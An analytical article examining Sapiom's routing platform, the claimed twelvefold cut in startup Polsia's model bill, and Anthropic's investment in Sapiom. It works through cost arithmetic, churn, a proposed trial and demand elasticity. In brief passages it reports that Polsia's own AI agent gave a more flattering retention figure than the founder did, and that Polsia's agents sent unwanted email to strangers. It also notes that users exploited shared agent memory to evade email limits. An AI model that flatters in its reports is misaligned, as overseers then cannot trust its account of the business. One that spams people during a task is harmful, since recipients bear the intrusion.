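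Cloud providers come closer to Sapiom's platform, which combines model choice, payment and spending limits. HKU SPACE's *Building pay-per-intelligence for AI agents* describes Amazon's AgentCore Payments, which lets agents pay for things within set limits. The company Ampersend used it to build a model service in which the agent picks a tier of model to suit the task and pays for each request.

Sapiom's main advantage was a single budget for models, searches and messages, with a cap on each run. But its rules covered only the services it supplied, so an agent with its own key to another service could spend there without Sapiom knowing. A company choosing today would probably be safest with a small prepaid balance to limit total spending and a cap on each run to catch loops early.

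## How strong the evidence for a tenfold saving is

Sapiom's main example is a startup called Polsia, and the figure for Polsia's new, lower bill comes only from Sapiom's founder. Polsia's founder has discussed the old bill at length in interviews, but he gave them before Sapiom announced the saving.

### Polsia and its bill

Polsia sells AI agents that set up and run small online businesses. Garfinkle (2026), in *The one-person unicorn*, describes the product as an AI "co-founder" said to build and run a whole company by itself. A customer types in an idea, or lets the agents propose one after researching the customer, and gets a website, a database and an email address. Every night one agent picks the next job, such as adding a feature or emailing possible buyers, and another agent does it. A subscription of about $50 a month pays for those nightly tasks and 15 more on request, according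 to Mixergy's *This AI generates $689K*, an interview from February. Polsia also takes 20% of what the customer's business earns.

Ben Broca, who also goes by Ben Cera, launched Polsia on 15 December 2025 and has no employees, according to Indie Hackers' *Growing a fully-autonomus business to a $500k/mo in 3 months*. He does have lawyers and four partner startups, and he works most closely with Sapiom. He was in Sapiom's offices when he recorded a second interview, Mixergy's *Polsia*, published on 27 May.

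In February Broca was using Claude Opus 4.6, which he called the best model, for everything his customers used directly. He had already raised the subscription price from $29 because he was losing money on each customer. By May he said his Anthropic bill was about $1 million a month, and $1.5 million for the latest month. Sapiom's founder, Ilan Zerbib, gave a figure of $1.2 million in August, which is between those two, so the old bill is the best-supported number in the story.

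Broca also explained how the bill got so high. At first a coding task took ten or fifteen minutes and cost about $1, roughly what a subscription brings in per task. As customers' programs grew, Opus could spend hours trying to fix a bug. Some tasks then cost $30 to $50, while Polsia still charged about $1.

Albergotti reports that Broca hired Sapiom to run a series of evaluations, which presumably tested how well different models did Polsia's work. Zerbib said the bill was about $100,000 a month afterwards. Albergotti calls this a tenfold cut in token consumption. In dollars the cut is twelvefold, or 92%, and it could have come from using cheaper tokens rather than fewer.

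### Revenue, churn and doubts

Polsia's projected revenue of $10 million a year is about $833,000 a month. Its old model bill was 144% of that and its new one is 12%. Under the old bill, Polsia paid about $367,000 a month more for models than it took in from customers.

The $10 million is a run rate, which Broca calculated by multiplying the last 30 days' revenue by twelve. Ads made up 10% to 15% of it, and Polsia has to pass most of that money on to Meta. Excluding ad revenue raises the new bill's share of revenue only slightly, to about 14%.

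A run rate is a poor guide to a year's revenue when customers leave quickly. Broca told Mixergy that about half of Polsia's customers left in the first month and about half of the rest in the second. The Currency's *The rise of million dollar companies with just one employee* reports that Polsia has 10,000 paying customers. At those rates, about 2,500 would still be paying two months later.

In *How a Solo Founder Cloned Himself With AI*, Broca had Polsia's own AI agent answer questions from henrythe9th, and the agent gave a much higher figure for second-month retention, 85%. The two figures may cover different periods or use different definitions of retention, but the founder's is less flattering to Polsia and more likely to be right.

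Other people have doubted the revenue itself. Some readers of the Indie Hackers article thought it was fake or mostly marketing. In May the Mixergy interviewer, Andrew Warner, asked Broca to show his account with Stripe, which handles Polsia's payments. Broca declined and said he would do it on Twitter instead. Warner also asked about complaints that Polsia's websites all looked alike and that its agents sent unwanted email. Broca said about 10% of the businesses on the platform had earned at least a dollar, and the most he had seen one earn was $3,000 or $4,000.

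None of this is evidence that the bill didn't fall. If Polsia's revenue were half what Broca claims, the new bill would be 24% of revenue instead of 12%, but the cut would still be twelvefold. The churn matters more, because it could have lowered the bill without Sapiom. Polsia's most expensive customers had large programs, which take time to build up, while new customers start with small programs and cheap tasks. If many of the expensive customers left between the two bills, and that alone halved the bill, Sapiom would have needed only a sixfold cut to explain the rest of the fall.

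### The arithmetic of a twelvefold cut

Suppose a company moves a share *w* of its spending to cheaper models that cost *r* times as much as the old ones. If it uses as many tokens as before:

remaining cost = (1 − *w*) + *w* × *r*

The table gives the remaining bill as a percentage of the old one.

| Share of spending moved | New price one fifth of old | New price one twentieth of old | New models free |
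|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60% | 52.5% | 50% |
| 75% | 40% | 28.8% | 25% |
| 90% | 28% | 14.5% | 10% |
| 95% | 24% | 9.75% | 5% |

Moving 95% of spending to models at a twentieth of the price gives just over a tenfold saving. Polsia's new bill is 8.3% of the old one. To cut its bill that much by moving 95% of its spending, Polsia would need models at about one twenty-eighth of the price. Even if the new models were free, it would have to move at least 91.7% of its spending.

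Some models are that cheap. On the uncached 100-step run used earlier, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash costs about one thirty-fourth as much as Claude Opus 5.5. Muse-Spark-Open costs nearly a third as much as Opus, so moving 95% of spending to it would cut the bill only to 34% of its original size. If price alone explains Polsia's saving, then nearly all of its spending moved to very cheap models.

Prompt caching may make the saving smaller. Polsia built its agents on Anthropic's Agent SDK, according to henrythe9th. Such toolkits normally handle caching, so Polsia was probably already getting a discount on repeated text. If Opus 5.5 charges a tenth of the normal price for cached text, as most older Claude models do, the 100-step run costs about $6.09 with caching. The same run costs $1.27 on DeepSeek without caching, so DeepSeek's price advantage shrinks from thirty-fourfold to less than fivefold. Moving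 95% of spending would then save only 75%. Sapiom could have avoided this reduction by caching text on its own servers, but it has not said whether it did.

Using fewer tokens makes the target much easier to reach. If Polsia's agents used half as many tokens as before, and 95% of the spending again moved to cheaper models, those models would need to cost about an eighth of the old price for a twelvefold cut.

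### Why 95% of cases is not 95% of spending

Zerbib's remark that an expensive frontier model makes no sense "in 95% of cases" doesn't establish the 95% in the formula, because *w* is a share of money and cases can differ enormously in cost.

Polsia's agents completed 25,444 tasks on one day in the spring, according to henrythe9th. At that rate, they would complete about 763,000 tasks in a 30-day month, and a monthly bill of $1.2 million would average roughly $1.57 per task. Broca's $30 to $50 must therefore have applied to a small minority of tasks. If ordinary tasks cost $1 and hard ones $40, about 1.5% of tasks were hard, and they accounted for about 37% of the bill.

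Suppose Sapiom had moved the cheapest 95% of tasks and left the other 5% on Claude. The tasks it moved would make up only 60% of the spending. Even if the replacement models were free, 40% of the bill would remain, which is a 2.5-fold saving.

This estimate is crude. The task count covers a single day, which may not fall in the month of the $1.2 million bill, and it may include tiny jobs that cost much less than $1. But if it does, the spending was even more concentrated in the hard tasks. A twelvefold cut almost certainly had to include the long coding tasks, either because cheaper models took them over or because the agents stopped working on them for hours. If cheaper models took them over, they took on the work where weaker models are most likely to fail.

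### What else changed at Polsia

Broca was already choosing between models before he used Sapiom. He told Mixergy that he sent some work to Sonnet and Haiku, Anthropic's cheaper models, though he still used a lot of Opus. He had therefore already made some of the savings possible from switching among Claude models, and a further twelvefold cut probably depended on using other companies' models for most of the work.

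That was the plan he described in May. Sapiom was providing the harness, the software that runs an agent around its model, and the two companies were looking at renting chips to run other models. If Polsia now rents chips, the $100,000 may or may not include the rent. A company's token bill can fall a long way when it starts paying for computing separately.

Polsia was also changing its product in ways that would save tokens whichever model it used. Broca was building ready-made modules so that the coding agent didn't have to write a new login page or checkout for every customer, and reorganising the code so that agents could navigate it. He had deleted the memory files his agents shared, after some users exploited them to get around limits on email, and he planned to restrict or stop the emails to strangers. Another partner was supplying a web browser designed to be cheaper for agents to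 use. Sapiom may deserve credit for some of these changes, since Broca said it helped with a lot of the infrastructure, but a customer wouldn't get them by signing up for Router.

He wanted a free version and a cheaper subscription, which would have pushed the bill up by bringing in more users. Without monthly task counts, it is impossible to tell whether the agents were doing more work for $100,000 or much less.

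There is even less information about quality. When Warner asked what customers complained about, Broca said "sometimes it's bugs" and immediately turned to the move away from running everything on Anthropic, whose model he called perfect. He then digressed to the size of the bill and never said whether the move had caused the bugs. His answer is at most a hint that the move hurt quality, and Polsia's customers had plenty of bugs while it was still using Opus.

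Polsia also had good reason to accept worse work from cheaper models. With 10,000 customers, its old bill was $120 a month per customer, compared with about $83 in revenue, and its new bill is $10. Polsia had been losing money on the average customer, so it would be better off even if the cheaper models drove many customers away. Polsia's switch, which it presumably kept, therefore doesn't show that the new models did the work as well.

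### The 75% saving and other companies' claims

Sapiom's press release gives a different figure, a 75% reduction in inference costs for one unnamed customer "after moving their agents to Sapiom". Sapiom displays this figure beside the size of the funding round. The release doesn't explain how the customer measured the saving, over what period or on what work.

A 75% saving would have cut Polsia's bill by a factor of four, to $300,000. Oddly, Sapiom put this smaller figure in its release on the same day that Zerbib described a 92% saving. The simplest explanation is that the figures come from different customers, and that the unnamed one agreed to have its figure in the release. Both figures could also be Polsia's, with 75% being the saving for the same amount of work. The rest of the fall would then mean that Polsia's agents were doing about two-thirds less work. This is only a guess, but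 Sapiom could easily rule it out.

Sapiom chose these examples from what Albergotti says are a few thousand customers. It has not published an average or median saving, or said how many customers saved nothing.

Companies that sell routing alone claim much smaller savings. Goldman reported savings of up to 30%, and The Pragmatic Engineer's newsletter *The Pulse* lists claims of 20–25% for Factory's router and around 30% for Not Diamond's. Larger figures come from companies that have moved work to open-weight models. A separate edition of *The Pulse* reports that Pinterest saves more than 90% by dropping frontier models.

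The last column of the table shows how much spending each company would have to move to models at a twentieth of the price, calculated with the formula.

| Case | Claimed saving | Spending moved |
|---|---|---|
| Polsia, with Sapiom | 92% | 96% |
| Pinterest | Over 90% | Over 95% |
| Sapiom's unnamed customer | 75% | 79% |
| Not Diamond | About 30% | 32% |
| Factory | 20–25% | 21–26% |

Polsia's saving is therefore believable for a company that has nearly stopped using frontier models, and Pinterest's claim suggests that Polsia is not unique. A router that still sends hard tasks to Claude is unlikely to save as much.

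Uber's figures are more useful because they cover a whole piece of work. A code review costs Uber $0.30 with the most expensive open-weight model it uses, compared with $0.50 to $2.50 with frontier models. That is a saving of 40% to 88%, depending on which frontier model it replaces. Uber says its wider cost-cutting programme didn't noticeably affect the quality of its agents' code. But these are still a buyer's own figures, and the prices don't show whether the cheaper reviews catch as many mistakes.

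Nobody independent appears to have measured Sapiom's savings. The closest evidence comes from academic work on routing. Yang and colleagues' trained router saved 53% on coding tasks without solving fewer of them, and the best router that Li and colleagues tested saved 32% on single questions. Neither experiment included Sapiom or tried to replace frontier models almost entirely.

### A trial that would settle it

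The right measure is the cost of each task that an agent completes successfully:

cost per success = total cost / number of successful tasks

Suppose 1,000 tasks cost $1,570 on Polsia's old models and 900 succeed, so each success costs $1.74. If the same tasks cost a twelfth as much on the new models, or $131, and 700 succeed, each success costs 19 cents, a ninefold saving. If Polsia then reruns the 300 failures on the old models, and they succeed at the old models' usual rate, this adds $471 and brings the total to 970 successes at 62 cents each. The saving is then less than threefold, although the price per task on the new models hasn't changed.

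Polsia has enough customers to run a proper trial. It could divide them at random into three groups:

- **Old:** Claude models and the old software.
- **Improved:** Claude models with the new modules, shorter records and well-managed caching.
- **Sapiom:** the same improvements, with Sapiom choosing and serving the models.

Comparing Old with Improved would show how much Polsia could have saved without changing models. A company considering Router needs the comparison between Improved and Sapiom, which would show how much more the cheaper models save.

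The trial should assign whole customers to each group, rather than single tasks. An agent that writes messy code makes the next task harder for whichever model gets it, which is how Polsia's costs got out of control. If the groups shared customers, Claude's costs would include fixing the cheaper models' code, or the cheaper models would benefit from Claude's tidier code. The trial should also last at least two or three months, because a new program is too small for the problem to appear.

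Polsia would have to decide in advance what counts as success. For coding tasks, success could mean passing a set of tests and needing no repair within two weeks. For emails and web pages, people could judge the results without knowing which group they came from. The total cost should include failed runs, retries, rented chips, Sapiom's fees and any time people spend on repairs. Polsia should also publish which models it used and what share of the spending went to each.

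Polsia was completing more than 25,000 tasks a day, which is enough to detect a small fall in the success rate. For an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 90% to 87%, each group needs about 1,800 tasks, or several times that if tasks from the same customer tend to succeed or fail together. The main expense would be keeping one group on the old models, which at $120 per customer per month would cost $60,000 a month for 500 customers. That is a lot for a startup, but not much for Sapiom, which has just raised $35 million and wants to prove its product works.

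## Why Anthropic backs a company that lowers spending on its models

Polsia's old bill of $1.2 million a month was all for Anthropic's models. If the new bill is $100,000, Anthropic has lost at least $1.1 million a month, or $13.2 million a year, from one customer. That is nearly as much as Sapiom raised from all its investors in February 2026, when Anthropic first invested.

### Anthropic's stake

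Anthropic took part in the $15.75 million seed round, but it is unclear whether it invested in the August round. Sapiom credited it with "continued backing", which could mean it bought more shares or kept the ones it had.

No account of either round gives the amount Anthropic invested, but it was certainly small relative to Anthropic's revenue, which was $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026 according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026). That is about $7.6 million an hour, so Anthropic takes in as much as the entire seed round in roughly two hours.

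The money could have come through the Anthology Fund, which Menlo Ventures launched with Anthropic in 2024 to back AI startups. Anthropic described the fund as a $100 million initiative "financed by Menlo". An Anthropic manager told AIwire (2024) that Anthropic supports founders with computing credits and technical guidance. By June 2026, the fund had invested about $250 million in more than 60 companies, according to The Next Web (2026).

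The one hint of a connection is in Menlo Ventures' *Q3 2025 Anthology Fund Update* (2025), which lists "AI payments infrastructure" among the quarter's investments without naming the company. Zerbib had founded Sapiom by the end of that quarter, and it fits the description, but other startups might too. If the company was Sapiom, the money came from Menlo, and Anthropic may have contributed only its name and some credits.

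Anthropic probably bought shares itself, because the February announcements list it separately from Menlo. The listing isn't conclusive, because the law firm Sidley also listed OpenAI and Shopify, whose staff seem to have invested as individuals.

Anthropic's partner in the fund, Menlo Ventures, was also willing to invest in a router. Menlo's *Q2 2025 Update from the Anthology Fund* (2025) lists OpenRouter, later Sapiom's main rival, among the companies in which the fund had led a round or increased its investment. Menlo doesn't require companies in the fund to use Anthropic's models, and it makes some investments for their "strategic benefit to Anthropic".

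### Twenty-four customers to replace one

The Next Web called Anthropic's investment "the awkward part" of the story. Neither its article nor Albergotti's quotes Anthropic. The only explanation in either comes from Zerbib, who told Albergotti that lower costs help the makers of frontier models in the long run, because companies will build more agents and some of the work will need the most powerful models.

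Polsia's figures show how much growth this would take. If half of the $100,000 bill still goes to Anthropic, Polsia pays it $50,000 a month, and Anthropic needs 24 such customers to replace one that paid $1.2 million. In general:

customers needed = old bill / (new bill × Anthropic's share of it)

Anthropic would need 48 if its share of the new bill is a quarter, and 120 if it is a tenth. Even if it kept the whole bill, it would need 12. Half is a reasonable guess for its share. If the replacement models cost a twentieth as much as Claude, about $42,000 of the new bill would go to Claude and $58,000 to everything else.

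Polsia could also make up the difference by growing. With the same mix of models, it would have to complete about 600,000 tasks a day instead of 25,000.

The old bill couldn't have lasted, though, since Polsia was paying more for models than it received from customers. If Polsia had run out of money after six months, Anthropic would have collected $7.2 million. At $50,000 a month, Anthropic would need 12 years to collect the same amount. Keeping Polsia as a customer with a smaller bill is better for Anthropic only if Polsia was about to fail or leave.

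The new customers also have to be companies that wouldn't otherwise have paid for Claude. A company that would have built its agent on Claude anyway, and now sends half its spending elsewhere, is a loss to Anthropic and doesn't count toward the 24. Anthropic's revenue rose 45% in the third quarter, which Mowshowitz considered slow for the company. The increase was about $5.2 billion, as much as 1,450 customers like the old Polsia would pay in a quarter, and most of it surely had nothing to do with routers.

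Zerbib expects trillions of agents within three years, compared with perhaps 10 million to 50 million software developers. Growth on that scale would far exceed a factor of 24. However, he also said most of it would come from agents doing simple tasks, and that a frontier model doesn't make sense in 95% of cases. The agents he expects to multiply are therefore the ones least likely to use Claude. The remaining 5% would still be an enormous market, but that argument depends on a forecast for which Albergotti's report gives no basis.

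### How demand responds to price

Economists measure this kind of response with price elasticity, which is roughly the percentage by which use rises when the price falls by 1%. At an elasticity of 1, use rises just enough to keep total spending the same. If the elasticity is higher, a price cut increases spending, and if it is lower, spending falls. For a price that falls by a factor of *k*, with a constant elasticity *ε*:

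new total spending / old total spending = *k*^(*ε* − 1)

The table applies this to a case where the cost of agents' work falls twelvefold and Anthropic's share of the spending falls from 100% to 50%.

| Elasticity | Use, compared with before | Total spending | Anthropic's revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 7.3 times | 61% | 30% |
| 1.0 | 12 times | 100% | 50% |
| 1.1 | 15 times | 128% | 64% |
| 1.28 | 24 times | 200% | 100% |
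| 1.5 | 42 times | 346% | 173% |

Anthropic breaks even at an elasticity of about 1.28. If it kept only a quarter of the spending, it would need about 1.56.

The most direct estimate is lower than either. In *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) studied how companies bought model access through OpenRouter and Microsoft's Azure. They put the short-run elasticity "just above one" and concluded that there was limited scope for the Jevons paradox, in which making something more efficient increases its total use. At an elasticity of 1.1, Anthropic would lose about a third of its revenue from the customers concerned.

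That estimate is preliminary, and because it is a short-run figure, it probably misses some of the growth Zerbib has in mind. Companies need time to think of new agents and build them. About half of the organisations in KPMG's survey had also delayed or scaled back agents because of cost, so some demand is already waiting for lower prices. But the estimate is based on ordinary price differences and may not hold for a twelvefold fall.

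*State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens of use on OpenRouter, describes demand as inelastic overall, because businesses with important tasks keep paying for expensive models, including Claude Sonnet. But it also reports that when some models became very cheap and fast, people used them for far more tasks and consumed more tokens in total. The first finding is reassuring for Anthropic about the customers it already has, but the second is less helpful because the extra tokens were on the cheap models.

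Agents have been using more tokens as prices have fallen, but it isn't clear that lower prices caused the increase. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) reports that the average request from a coding agent grew from 41,000 tokens in March 2026 to 118,000 in October, while the price, adjusted for quality, fell. Its estimates of the effect of price range from −0.12 to +0.19 depending on the method, so even the direction of the effect is uncertain. Developers also give longer and harder jobs to more capable models, which would increase the tokens per request even if prices had stayed the same.

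The way companies use their savings better supports Zerbib's argument. Fradkin presented an earlier version of the pricing research at the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2025) and reported that the average price weighted by use had stayed fairly flat even as the price of a given level of intelligence fell. Companies were buying better models instead of paying less. According to a later journal version, quoted by asator in *LLMs werden radikal billiger*, the median intelligence score of the models in use, weighted by tokens, rose from 0.30 to 0.44 during 2025.

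Buyers moved up to more capable models as the whole market got cheaper, which is good for a company that sells some of the most capable ones. But Router saves money by moving work down to cheaper models. Polsia might eventually spend its savings on more Claude usage, but nothing in its case so far suggests that it has.

Anthropic has cut its own prices since August, which suggests it thinks lower prices are worth offering. But it keeps all the extra demand created by its own price cuts, while it has to share the demand Sapiom creates with the makers and hosts of other models.

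### Other reasons to invest

Anthropic doesn't explain its investment in either article, so the other possible motives are inferences. The simplest is that it made a small investment in a different product. In February, Zerbib was selling payments and access to services, under the slogan "Reasoning × Access = Capability". Anthropic supplies the reasoning. An agent that can buy its own servers and send its own text messages can do longer jobs, which use more tokens. If that pitch was right, Sapiom would have increased spending on Claude.

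There were already signs of the later product. Gradient's *Investing in Sapiom* (2026), published the day before the seed announcement, describes a "routing and trust layer" that helps agents choose suppliers partly on cost. Operator Collective, another seed investor, wrote that Sapiom was starting with the ability to see costs. But Gradient's examples of suppliers were services such as text messaging and image generation, and Gradient didn't mention replacing Claude with something cheaper. Anthropic could have foreseen that a company routing other services by price would one day route model calls too, but the investment could make sense without that foresight.

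This explains Anthropic's February investment well, but only partly explains why it was still a backer in August. If Anthropic simply kept its stake, no further explanation is needed, because a small shareholder usually can't stop a startup from changing direction and shares in a private company are hard to sell. If it bought more shares in August, it already knew about Router and must have had some other reason.

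One reason might be access to Sapiom's data. Sapiom records which model answered each call and what it cost, so it can see which kinds of work its customers move from Claude to other models. Anthropic sees only the calls its customers make to its own models, so Sapiom's data would help it set prices. However, there is no evidence that Sapiom shares this data with Anthropic, and customers would have good reason to object if it did.

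Anthropic may also have thought that these customers would leave anyway. In June, an early Anthropic investor told Axios that companies were starting to notice how much they spent on Claude. Matt Rogers, chief executive of Mill, called the risk of businesses switching to cheaper models "existential", according to Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026). By May, Broca was already looking for a way to run other models. If a customer is about to leave completely, Anthropic benefits from a router that keeps some of that customer's work on Claude.

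In Polsia's case, though, Anthropic would earn more on average with Sapiom only if Polsia's chance of leaving without it were above about 96%. Without Sapiom, Anthropic gets $1.2 million a month if Polsia stays and nothing if it leaves. With Sapiom, it gets $50,000 a month.

But refusing to invest in Sapiom would have protected very little revenue, because there are dozens of routers on the market and Polsia could have found another. A stake at least gives Anthropic a share of the gains if Sapiom succeeds, though it is a poor hedge against the lost revenue. If Anthropic owned 2% of Sapiom, for example, Sapiom's value would have to rise by $660 million for the gain on that stake to match one year of lost revenue from Polsia.

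The last possibility is that Anthropic was short of computing capacity and could sell the tokens Polsia gave up to someone else. If so, it would lose little revenue when a customer left over price. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing at roughly $800 billion and expects it to need more.

The same commitments become risky if demand slows. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) points out that Anthropic would still owe the money, while its customers can leave at any time. Anthropic's adjusted operating margin was 11% in the third quarter, so if its costs were entirely fixed, an 11% fall in revenue would wipe out that profit. Scarce capacity might explain why Anthropic didn't mind Sapiom in 2026, but it is a weak reason to own part of Sapiom for years.

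Other model makers are in the same position. Gradient invested in Sapiom before the seed round, and SiliconANGLE identifies it as a fund of Alphabet, whose subsidiary Google makes the Gemini models. OpenAI has reportedly backed Poetic, a startup that claims to use fewer tokens. Backing a company like Poetic could be easier to justify than backing Sapiom. If an agent halves its tokens but stays on OpenAI's models, OpenAI needs only twice as much work to recover the revenue, and each task uses less of its computing capacity. Sapiom's largest savings come from moving work to other companies' models.

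The most likely explanation seems to be that Anthropic made a small early investment and had no strong reason to abandon it. This explanation requires the fewest assumptions and fits the wording of Sapiom's release. Zerbib's argument may have made the investment easier to defend later, but he had a strong interest in making that argument because he needs Anthropic as both a shareholder and a supplier.

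### Anthropic's position on open-weight models

The opposing view is that Sapiom's savings are revenue taken from model makers. In the short run, this is true of Polsia's bill. A twelvefold saving also requires moving nearly all the spending to very cheap models. Most of these are open-weight, so Anthropic's attitude to open-weight models matters to Sapiom.

That attitude led to a public dispute less than two weeks before the funding round. Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, had come close to the best American models, and some US officials were reportedly considering a ban on American companies using such models. Technology companies responded by signing Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a letter dated 24 July that compares open weights to the open-source software that now supports most of the internet. OpenAI and Google signed within days. Anthropic was the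 only frontier lab that declined to sign, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026).

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied on 27 July in a statement published by Anthropic. He wrote that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and he called those without dangerous capabilities "a public good" that costs nothing beyond the computing needed to run them. He acknowledged that stopping American businesses from using these models would protect American AI companies from competition, but wrote that this "has never been my goal".

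Amodei supports three other measures: keeping powerful chips and chipmaking equipment from China, stopping large-scale distillation (training one model on another's outputs), and requiring safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. He refused to sign because he disagreed with the letter's claims that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop and that wide access helps defenders more than attackers. He worries most about biology, because a capable model might help someone make a dangerous virus quickly, while a defence could take years. Nobody can withdraw the weights of such a model once they are public.

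Critics doubted that safety was his only motive. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026), published before OpenAI signed the letter, notes that labs with closed models stand to benefit when officials scrutinise open ones. Mike Masnick argued in Techdirt's *Anthropic Says It’s Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* (2026) that Anthropic wanted to ban everything that makes open-weight models good. He also found it hard to accept complaints about distillation from a company that had trained its own models on other people's work and paid a large settlement over pirated books.

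Amodei is correct that the measures are not a ban, but they would help Anthropic's business, as his critics say. He wrote that distillation can bring Chinese models to within a few months of the American frontier. Without distillation, the gap would be wider, and a router could safely move fewer hard tasks away from Claude. Sapiom could keep serving the models it already had, but their successors might improve more slowly, and a required safety test could delay the most capable ones.

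None of this conflicts with Anthropic owning part of Sapiom. A customer that moves its simple work to a harmless open-weight model is doing something Amodei says he doesn't object to. The investment isn't much evidence that he is sincere, though, because it was small and Anthropic made it more than five months before the dispute.
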